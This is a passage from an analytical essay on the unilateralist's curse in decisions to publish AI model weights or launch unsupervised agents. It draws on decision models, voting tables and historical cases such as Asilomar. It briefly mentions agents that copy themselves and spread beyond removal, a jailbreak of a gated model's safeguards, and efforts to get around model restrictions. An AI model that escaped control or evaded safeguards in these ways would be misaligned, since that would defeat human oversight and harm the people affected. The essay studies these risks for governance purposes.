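Most of the calculations so far assume naive actors. A more careful actor could correct for the curse without consulting anybody. Bostrom and colleagues describe how an actor can do this by asking what the act would be worth in the decisive case, where nobody else acts. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model anyway, a developer's choice changes little. The choice matters only if every other developer holds back, and in that case the others have probably judged publication to be harmful.

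### Acting only on a high estimate

Bidders can protect themselves from the winner's curse in the same way. Before bidding for a drilling site, an oil company can estimate what the site would be worth if every rival's geologists were less optimistic than its own. This estimate is lower than the company's original one, and a rational company bids no more than the lower figure, a practice economists call bid shading.

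The problem would be easier if actors could see each other's estimates. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot disagree once they all know each other's conclusions. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people start from the same assumptions, or that they could easily share honest estimates. Actors can shade without communicating, by acting only when their own estimates exceed a cutoff above zero.

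To work out the cutoff, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible acts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors follow the same curve. If all N actors use the cutoff T, the group can expect

∫ V f(V) [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV,

where f(V) is how common acts of value V are and the square bracket is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. The best cutoff makes this total as large as possible. It is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

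The correction behind the figure for four actors has two parts. An estimate of 1 by itself implies an expected value of only 0.5, because errors are as large as the real differences between acts, so on average half of a high estimate is error. If the other three actors all have estimates below 1, the expected value falls to zero.

The same calculation gives a cutoff of about 2.49 for 100 actors:

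| Actors | Cutoff | Bad act (V* = −1) happens, naive actors | Bad act happens, with cutoff | Good act (V* = +1) missed, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 2.49 | nearly 100% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

With the right cutoff, a larger group is less likely to take a bad action and less likely to miss a good one. Members act only on a very favourable estimate, and if the action is good, someone in a large group will usually have one.

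This result is impressive, but it requires the actors to know how many of them there are, how good such acts usually are and how large their errors tend to be, and to trust everyone else to use the same cutoff. If most launches of autonomous agents are harmful, the cutoff should be higher still. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method may typically be infeasible, since people can't do this sort of calculation reliably and the value of a real decision is seldom given as a single number.

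### Why rational actors would randomise

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse's central result depends on the actors being irrational. It takes its mathematics from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied trials in which conviction requires a unanimous vote, so one juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may then vote guilty too, reasoning that so many people can't all be wrong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that this can make a larger jury more likely to convict an innocent person.

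A release decision has the same structure, with holding back in place of the guilty vote. In the post's model, an act is equally likely to be good or bad. Each actor gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right with a known probability. The actors all want the same outcome and can't communicate.

In a group of 15 actors whose signals are right 75% of the time, each might simply follow their own signal. An actor with a favourable signal would then make a difference only if the other 14 held back, which would mean that all 14 had unfavourable signals. One of those cancels the favourable signal, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds against the act, so the chance that it is good is about one in 1.6 million. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This actor would do better to hold back, so it is not an equilibrium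 for everyone to follow their own signal.

They cannot all abstain either. If the other 14 would hold back whatever their signals, an actor learns nothing from their inaction. An actor with a favourable signal is still 75% confident that the act is good, and should go ahead. But if everyone reasons this way, they are all following their own signals again.

The post's solution is for each actor to hold back after an unfavourable signal and act only some of the time after a favourable one. Others' inaction is then weak evidence against the act, because some of them may have had favourable signals and held back anyway. In equilibrium, this evidence exactly cancels one favourable signal. If a is the accuracy of the signals and g is the chance of acting on a favourable one, this happens when

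a / (1 − a) × [(1 − ag) / (1 − (1 − a)g)]^(N − 1) = 1,

provided that acting wrongly and holding back wrongly are equally costly. An actor then needs to be at least 50% confident to act. For the 15 actors, g is about 15%. Each of the other 14 who holds back raises the odds against the act by about 8%, which compounds to a factor of three.

| How 15 actors decide | Bad act happens | Good act missed |
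|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each acts on about 15% of favourable signals | 43% | 18% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Randomising more than halves the chance of a bad act, but the group is still wrong about 30% of the time overall, compared with 25% for one member deciding alone. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy". Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that giving actors different roles could plausibly work better than having them all follow the same strategy.

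Adding more actors barely changes these figures. As the group grows, the chance of a bad act settles at about 42% and the chance of missing a good one at about 19%. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large group with the right cutoff makes very few mistakes, because an estimate drawn from a bell curve can occasionally be overwhelming evidence, while the post's signals are never more than 75% reliable. Evidence that a new kind of agent will benefit the world is probably more like the post's weak signals.

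The results also depend on how much worse a bad act is than a missed opportunity. If actors need to be 70% confident that an act is good, instead of 50%, a bad act happens only 12% of the time, but they miss a good one 67% of the time. If a bad act is more than three times as bad as missing a good one, they need to be more than 75% confident, and nobody acts because no signal is that reliable. Many people would say that launching an agent that might spread until nobody could remove it meets this condition. If they are right, rational actors with evidence this weak would never launch one.

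When the best shared strategy is to randomise, actors have little incentive to stick to it. Armstrong proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium. He also proved that when this strategy involves randomising, one actor can change its own probabilities without making the expected outcome worse. If one of the 15 actors acts on every favourable signal, the chance of a bad act rises from 43% to 55%, and the chance of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. The overall error rate stays at 30%, so this actor has no reason to stop. If all 15 do the same, the chance of a bad act returns to 98.7%.

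A company also seems unlikely to decide at random whether to publish a model. Bostrom and colleagues had already described the randomised strategy in a footnote to their 2013 paper, using the example of a green light that is right 75% of the time. In practice, an actor would more likely demand stronger evidence, which has a similar effect if some actors have such evidence.

Even a little communication can change the analysis. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts (1997)* extends the jury model in two separate ways, by allowing limited discussion among jurors and by allowing mistrials. With either addition, jurors can rationally vote according to their own signals under general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Developers considering publication can usually talk to each other, but hobbyists considering a launch may not know that the others exist.

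### What other people's inaction shows

To correct for the curse, people launching AI agents would need to know roughly how many others could launch similar ones. A cutoff that suits a group of one size can fail badly in a larger or smaller group. If 100 actors think there are only four of them and use a cutoff of 1, an act worth −1 happens 90% of the time. If four actors think there are 100 of them, they miss an act worth +1 about 75% of the time. A leading developer can probably name most of its rivals, but someone with a downloaded model might guess that a few dozen people could launch a similar agent, or many thousands.

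To correct for the curse, rational actors would also have to treat others' inaction as evidence against launching an agent. But they could object that most people who haven't launched one have never seriously thought about it. Those people may lack the skill or the interest, and in either case their inaction is not evidence about whether a launch would be good.

This reply has some force. Suppose signals are 75% accurate and everyone who considers a launch follows their own. If everybody has considered it, one person's inaction is enough to cancel a favourable signal. If only one person in 100 has, cancelling it takes the inaction of about 219 people. But the inaction of a large group can still be strong evidence. If one in 100 of 10,000 people had considered launching an agent, about 100 would have decided against it. A favourable signal would outweigh the inaction of all the others only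 if, on average, no more than about two of them had considered a launch.

Nobody knows the true number, so a would-be launcher can easily choose a convenient one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar uncertainty in 1939, after noticing that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. If none of them mentioned a bomb, they might have missed the possibility or decided to keep quiet about it, as Rotblat at first resolved to do.

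In discussing who should have a vote on such decisions, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the act was a bad idea and never developed the means. A programmer who thinks unsupervised agents are dangerous may never learn to build one, and would then look like someone who has no objection but lacks the skill. Counting only the people who are ready to launch an agent would leave out some of the strongest opinions against launching.

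The inference also requires a shared aim. A developer may keep its weights closed because it considers publication dangerous or because it wants to keep selling access to the model, and its restraint is weaker evidence of danger in the second case. A reckless or malicious actor has no reason to make the correction, and even among well-meaning actors the correction has to be widespread to work. If 90 of 100 actors use the cutoff of 2.49 and the other ten are naive, there is still an 82% chance that at least one of those ten goes ahead with an act worth −1.

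For many launches, an actor may be wrong to focus on the case where its own decision is decisive. If harm simply grows with the number of launches, the actor needs to ask only whether its own launch would do more good than harm, and the size of the group is no reason for a higher cutoff. Others' decisions can still be informative. Someone thinking of installing Automaton could see that thousands of people were already running it, but they were mostly enthusiasts, so their confidence was poor evidence that it was safe. The correction is better suited to publishing weights and to any launch that might spread beyond control.

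Armstrong argues that individuals often don't need to correct for the curse, because institutions catch their mistakes later. A researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, since many later stages exist to catch them. Armstrong also thinks small technology companies need to worry less than large ones, because regulators can more easily withdraw their products afterwards. These arguments offer little reassurance about releasing AI agents, because no later stage of testing follows a launch, and a regulator can't withdraw downloaded weights, however small the company that published them.

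### How people behave in practice

The LessWrong post is fairly optimistic that real people make this correction. It cites a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which individuals responded to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the group's verdict less well. It also cites a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) and describes the firms' bidding as impressively rational.

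Laboratory bidders have done worse. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* revisits a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers made offers to sellers who knew more about the object's value. In the version with a winner's curse, the average offer was 3.78. A rational buyer would have offered about 3.00, and even a buyer who ignored what a seller's acceptance implied would have offered only 3.56. In a version without a curse, the average offer was 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. The buyers evidently could choose a reasonable offer in the simpler version, but made mistakes when they had to allow for what the seller knew.

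Firms that bid in many auctions have specialists and can learn from their losses, as the engineers at Atlantic Richfield did. A developer about to publish a model has specialists but little comparable experience, and someone launching an agent at home probably has neither.

The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People often acted when their own information made the act look only slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing something that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and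 they knew the stakes were high, their reluctance to be solely responsible reduced the problem.

In one of the experiments, a prize was in one of two boxes. The group opened box A unless at least one player insisted on box B. Each player received a private hint with a stated chance of being right, and insisted on B only if the hint favored it strongly enough. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, fitted a simulation to the results. For a one-cent prize, the average player required a hint that was at least 76% reliable in a group of three and 78% in a group of 100. The best cutoffs were about 75% and 98%. Baldava made the simulation for a course, and its curves only approximate the data, but the gap between 78% and 98% is large. With a 78% cutoff, at least one player in a group of 100 would insist on B nearly every time the prize was in A.

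Raising the prize to a dollar added about four percentage points of caution. In a group of three, that made players slightly more careful than they needed to be, but in a group of 100 it made little difference. If these results carry over to AI, the few developers able to publish a leading model may be cautious enough without any calculation, especially if they expect the public to blame them for a disaster. The thousands of people who could launch an agent with that model are much less likely to be cautious enough, and those who can do it anonymously may not fear blame.

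## Deferring to the group, and the case against deferring

Few people are likely to correct for the curse well enough on their own, so Bostrom and colleagues also consider how actors could rely on one another. Under their principle of conformity, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should act alone, or block others alone, less often than their own judgement suggests. The reduction should be large enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They can achieve this by raising their own cutoff, sharing evidence with the others before deciding, or letting the group decide.

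If actors disagree because they know different things, they can pool what they know. In the earlier example of five actors and a release worth −1, at least one goes ahead 57.8% of the time if each acts alone. If the five average their estimates and act on the result, they go ahead 1.3% of the time. AI developers already produce some evidence that others can use. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological risk, it found that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models came within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts.

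But sharing evidence takes time, and actors may not know who the others are. The evidence may also be dangerous to share. A detailed account of how an agent kept itself running for months would help everyone judge whether to launch one, but it could also show some of them how to do it. Even people who have seen the same evidence often disagree about what to do.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that actors defer to the group in what they do but not in what they believe, or "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor who loses the argument can still think the others are wrong and keep telling them so. This should also help the group next time, because its members will still have separate opinions to contribute.

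Even an arbitrary rule would weaken the curse. If only the tallest of the five may act, the chance of a bad release falls from 57.8% to 15.9%. The group then depends on one person's errors, though, and nobody is likely to accept the rule. Bostrom and colleagues propose three more plausible norms:

- Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
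- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result, and encourage others to obey it.
- Act if and only if you think such a vote would come out in favour. This requires no communication.

They expect the best rule to be a mixture of these, depending on existing laws and how easily the actors can talk to each other.

### Existing institutions

A law that gives a decision to a court or regulator takes it from the most optimistic individual. Informal customs can do the same, and Bostrom and colleagues' example is the screening of scientific papers. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a rodent contraceptive reported a change to the mousepox virus that let it kill even immunised mice. People worried that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. The next year, another team reported making poliovirus artificially. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More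 Research of Concern?*, recounts that 32 journal editors, mostly American, then agreed on voluntary guidelines. The editors would change or reject a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits".

They have rarely used this power. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three received extra security review. Nature's publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them on security grounds. The fiercest dispute began in late 2011 over two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board wanted some details left out, but a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that editors and review bodies also eventually supported publishing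 work on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and making horsepox.

Perhaps few of these papers were dangerous, or perhaps reviewers had no good way of telling. Rappert points out that the official frameworks never explained how to weigh future benefits against future harms. *One Study, Two Paths* also describes a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on such papers. An author turned away by one journal could try another, so the least cautious journal would decide for all of them.

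A developer who wants to defer to an institution before publishing weights has little to defer to. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Obeying national law isn't enough either, because the curse then reappears among governments. The government with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it, and a model published in one country is available in all of them. Someone launching an agent at home is in a similar position. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that an institution may be biased, and deferring to it would then spread its bias to everyone.

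### Majority votes and unanimity

If the actors can communicate, they can vote. The table compares several rules for five actors with independent errors, where a bad act is worth −1 and a good one +1:

| Who decides | Bad act happens | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any two together | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One named person | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
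| Four of the five | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All five | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A majority vote does well because it follows the middle estimate, so one wildly optimistic member can't change the result. Stricter rules such as unanimity make sense mainly when a wrong release would do much more harm than a wrong refusal.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) starts from a standard framing of this choice by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. A group weighs the harm of accepting a bad proposal against the loss from rejecting a good one, and allows for how common each kind is. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common in the five-actor example. Requiring four votes is then better than requiring three if a wrongful release is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Requiring all five votes is best only if a wrongful release is more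 than about 149 times as bad. Releasing an agent that spread until nobody could remove it might be that bad. For most open-weight models, the ratio probably doesn't reach even 5.

Voting helps less when the actors make the same mistakes. A majority of the five actors approves the bad act about 6% of the time if their errors correlate at 0.2, and about 13% of the time if they correlate at 0.7, which is hardly better than leaving the decision to one person.

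A vote also has to bind the people who lose it. Suppose one of the five developers announces that it will follow its own judgement, and the other four vote without it, requiring three votes in favour. The chance of a bad publication rises from 3.1% to 17%.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have shown that scientists can hold back together, and in one case sharing an opinion was enough to stop an experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that could have put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned to object. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the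 plan a few months later.

But by the summer of 1973, other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, despite protests from many scientists.

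The meeting brought about 150 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a disorderly final morning. The organisers had stayed up drafting a statement that would let most work resume with safeguards, and they had to finish by noon. Berg had hoped to avoid a series of ballots but eventually called for shows of hands. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support something without seeing its wording.

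The scientists who lost the vote could still disagree, but they had good reason to comply. The day after the Asilomar meeting, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories funded by the American government. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money. The precedent shows that a small profession with one main funder can enforce a vote. The few companies able to publish a leading model are also a small group, but they have no common funder. The people with downloaded weights number in the thousands and have no common funder either.

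The dangers turned out to be minimal, so the pause delayed mostly harmless research. Some biologists had warned of such delays. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that precautions would slow the fight against cancer and that scientists should accept some risk. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the NIH relaxed its rules once researchers had more experience. The group could correct its excess caution, unlike the escape and spread of an organism.

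A meeting for the fiftieth anniversary produced nothing as binding. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), it drew 300 people from 25 countries and led to 27 separate appeals, each needing support from only 10% of attendees. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a case raised there. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, had left known human viruses out of its training data. This precaution depended on every user respecting it, and within a month of publication one user had put the viruses back and posted the altered model online.

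### Imagining a vote

People who might launch agents at home can't hold a vote, because most of them don't know that the others exist. They could still imagine a vote and launch only if they thought it would pass. This would restrain anyone who realised that they were unusually optimistic.

But people can misjudge opinions as well as consequences. Suppose most would-be launchers oppose a launch, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that most are in favour. Among five of them, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. Among 10,000, even a one-in-1,000 chance of this mistake makes a launch nearly certain. The same formula as before applies to the imagined vote, with errors about other people in place of errors about the agent.

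Estimating what others think may still be an improvement, because opinions are easier to check than the effects of a new technology. Someone thinking of installing Automaton could have read Buterin's objections and concluded that approval was far from general. Someone who discussed it only with other enthusiasts could easily have concluded the opposite. On some questions, even a careful guess about the majority view would be little better than chance. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

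### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms count only people able to act, who are often easy to identify. But people tend to acquire an ability because they want to use it. Suppose that launching an unsupervised agent has a value of −1, and that 1,000 programmers hear about such agents when the idea is new. About 159 of them wrongly think a launch would do good, and they all learn how to do it. Of the 841 who think it would do harm, one in ten learns anyway, for other reasons. About 243 people can now launch an agent, and they would vote 65% to 35% in favor of a launch, although 84% of the original group was against it.

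The vote could instead go to anyone competent to judge. This might give a vote back to opponents who never learned to build an agent, but somebody has to decide what counts as competence. At Asilomar, a British bacteriologist asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. They knew how to combine genes, but the question was partly about how diseases spread. Similarly, someone who can train a model may know little about whether internet providers could contain an agent that copies itself.

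The choice of experts also affects which dangers the group discusses. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar and would have improved the discussion of that threat.

There is also a moral case for including everyone the decision affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an act that only three people can take. Two of them support it, so a vote among the three would approve it, even though nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. Some scientists similarly argued in a 1975 open letter that the public had to take part in decisions about recombinant DNA. Participants at the Asilomar conference received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports Shobita Parthasarathy's criticism that the conference, a celebrated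 example of self-regulation, may have made it harder for scientists to take the wider world's concerns seriously.

An agent that spread through household devices could affect almost anyone. Nobody can poll the whole world before each launch, and most people know little about the subject, so the affected public would have to act through governments. A mixed panel seems more realistic for decisions about publishing weights. Developers would supply evidence but hold only a minority of the votes, and the panel's members would have to see test results that a company might prefer to keep private.

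Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding from the group's decision anyone who refuses to be bound by it. It seems unfair for a country or company to influence a decision it plans to ignore. Excluding it might encourage it to join and accept the result, but until it does, it can still act alone.

### Whether institutions already solve the problem

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but questions how often it matters. Drawing on an idea associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, he suggests that institutions may have a collective wisdom that individuals lack. Courts, markets and universities produce useful results from biased or mistaken people. An entrepreneur whose idea everybody else thinks worthless is probably wrong, but society gains from having many such people try. If they all deferred to the majority, society would lose the few good ideas along with the bad ones.

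This is a strong objection to applying the principle everywhere. The objection works for entrepreneurs because the losses from a bad product fall mainly on the founder and the investors, and customers can stop buying it. But the person who launches an agent may bear very little of the harm, and there may be no way to withdraw the agent.

Armstrong himself makes exceptions for cases of this kind. One is research that might make flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on internal reviews and other checks designed for ordinary experiments. Another is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect and regulate pollution, so nobody could catch the designer's mistake. Armstrong also makes an exception for future AI, and that future has at least begun, given what agents can now do without supervision.

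### Dissidents and whistle-blowers

Hornbein (2020), in the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted against the general opinion have done far more good than harm. Examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It is already hard to come up with a better idea, and most people face strong pressure to conform because dissenters risk losing their friends, funding or liberty. A general principle of conformity would add to that pressure. Hornbein would rather opponents of an act argue about its specific harms.

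Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that following their principle throughout history might not have made history go better, but reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also argue that the curse could have been useful in the past, by offsetting excessive respect for authority, but could be harmful now that scientists win prizes for originality. Both replies are plausible, but neither comes with evidence on whether the good cases outweigh the bad.

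Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, raises the related possibility that people already conform by about the right amount instinctively, so a deliberate effort would make them conform too much. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for large groups, because participants acted too often. But those participants were mostly making small private decisions and did not risk angering colleagues.

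Hornbein also allows for caution about weapons technology, but says its dangers are well known and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. Two of Bostrom and colleagues' examples suggest otherwise. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation because they believed nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb. Both cases were attempts by well-meaning individuals to do good with weapons knowledge, though it isn't clear that either decision was wrong on balance.

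The hardest case for the principle is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate, including people outside the government, might have voted for the leak. This is less convincing than it sounds, because outsiders couldn't have judged the documents without reading them, and anyone can justify an act by choosing an electorate that would approve of it. A commenter on Hornbein's post argues more convincingly that many of the people who kept the secret were involved in what the papers exposed. They were not simply judging the common good, so their silence was poor evidence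 that a leak would be harmful.

An employee of an AI company might face a similar choice. If managers are hiding a dangerous test result, the employee has little reason to defer to their agreement to keep quiet, and revealing the result would help everyone else judge the model. Leaking the model's weights would also inform people, but it would give all of them the dangerous ability.

### Whether deference protects a few companies

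If developers decide together who may publish a model, the largest of them could use the arrangement against their competitors. AI Frontiers warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create a "digital feudalism". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites evidence from one online marketplace that open models compete with closed ones for customers, so developers who vote to withhold an open model may also be voting to keep prices up. A majority vote is a good way to cancel honest mistakes, but it doesn't correct the bias from a commercial interest that most of the voters share.

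Restraint might also fail to keep the capability scarce. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI built a system to get around restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models. Sakana said the system matched those models' performance by coordinating several AI agents. If others can do this, deferring might preserve the leading companies' privileges while providing little safety.

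Developers are also unlikely to let rivals outvote them if they consider those rivals reckless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). In the model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals becomes more willing to go first as the possible catastrophe gets worse, so the most worried developers may race the hardest. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but it is closer to the race described earlier, because these developers care who acts.

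These are good reasons to give people other than developers a vote, and to defer only on releases that might do severe and lasting harm. They are weaker reasons for letting each developer decide alone, since that leaves the decision with whichever company has the most to gain or the most optimistic view of its own model. Mistakenly withholding a model is usually easier to correct than mistakenly publishing one, though a company that gains control of a market during the delay may be hard to dislodge.

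### How a launch compares with the helpful cases

The acts on Hornbein's list mostly lack the features that make an agent launch dangerous. A hospital could have stopped handwashing if the practice had made patients worse. The people Tubman led to freedom wanted to go, and those who tried to stop her were defending their own power, not the common good. Another of Hornbein's heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is remembered for not setting off something irreversible in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

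Ellsberg's leak was also irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish it from releasing an agent. But the leak left the public better able to decide what to do about the war, while an agent that kept spreading would leave people with fewer choices. They would have to spend money and effort removing it, whether or not they had wanted it released.

Someone who wants to launch an agent also loses less by waiting than Tubman's passengers would have. They could not wait for public opinion to change, but a launch that is a good idea this year will usually still be possible next year. In the meantime, a version of the agent with an off switch can do nearly all of the same work. The main exception is among cryptocurrency developers, who Hu and colleagues found remove human control so that nobody can steal the money an agent holds. An agent with a narrow task and no ability to copy itself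 might serve that purpose without much risk to anyone else.

Publishing weights has more in common with the helpful cases. Some of its benefits depend on nobody being able to withdraw the model, as Hugging Face found when it needed a model that would analyse a real attack. For most models, a developer has little reason to defer to a group that may include its competitors. But if a model could run an agent that spreads beyond control, the developer is in effect deciding on behalf of its most optimistic downloader, and the case for deferring is nearly as strong as it is for launching such an agent.

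## Access rules and agreements that leave fewer people able to act alone

Deference restrains only the people who agree to defer. If nine developers hold a vote and respect it, a tenth can still publish, and a hobbyist who has never heard of the principle of conformity can still launch an agent. Access rules, technical checks and laws can restrain people who haven't agreed to anything. They reduce the risk by limiting how many people can act, how likely each of them is to act, or how much harm one launch can do.

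### How large a reduction is needed

Suppose again that a launch is plainly bad (V* = −3), so each naive actor has a 0.135% chance of making it. Keeping the total risk under 5% requires

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N < 0.05,

which means that no more than 37 people can be able to act. If 10,000 people could launch the agent, a rule would have to stop more than 99.6% of them. Changing either of the other two quantities by a similar factor would also work:

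| What changes | Before | Needed for a risk under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People able to launch | 10,000 | 37 |
| Each person's chance of launching | 1 in 741 | 1 in 195,000 |
| Share of launches that take hold | All | 1 in 264 |

Several moderate measures can reduce the risk as much as one extreme measure, because the number of people able to launch an agent, the chance that each does so, and the chance that a launch takes hold multiply together. If 1,000 people can launch an agent, each is a fifth as likely to do so as before, and one launch in six takes hold, the risk is 4.4%.

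Each person's chance of launching is, on paper, the easiest of the three to change. Under the bell curve, evidence that cut everyone's typical error by a third would be enough. But under the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, somebody among the 10,000 would still almost certainly launch after the same improvement. Without that improvement, the number of people who could safely have the ability to act is 7 under the Laplace distribution, compared with 37 under the bell curve. I would not rely on better evidence alone, because the result depends so heavily on how often people are wildly wrong.

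The figure of 37 also assumes that everyone is well-meaning and decides once. If each person reconsiders ten times, making a new error each time, the limit falls to three people. If one of the 37 is reckless and accepts up to 2 units of harm, the risk rises from 4.9% to about 20%. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.7, the limit would rise to somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people. On any of these assumptions, a provider could keep a list of everyone with access, which nobody could do for a model that anyone can download.

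### Gated access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. At first it gave the model only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, which were to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems as part of an effort called Project Glasswing. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with the same base model and extra safeguards. An older model answered any requests that touched on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

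The split in access has continued. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names now refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Glasswing reduced the number of people who could use the model. The later split does less to reduce the number who can launch an agent, because anyone with a Fable account still can. But the agent should be less able to break into other machines, and Anthropic can cut it off, so the split mainly limits the damage one launch can do.

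On June 12, in Fable's first week, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was so complicated to follow. The safeguards had lasted three days, but Anthropic could still withdraw the model from everyone, and no one could have done this with Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it.

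Restricting access to a model also loses its value once an open model matches its abilities. The Stimson Center cites Lambert's estimate that open models lag by six to nine months, and expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. Glasswing's benefit therefore depends on how many flaws its members fix before then.

### Publishing weights in tiers

A developer that wants to publish weights can still hold back its most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. They would like government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. At present, each developer sets its own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan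 and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general ability that summer. They acknowledge that general ability isn't the same as weapons risk, but no common test could show whether R1 was dangerous too.

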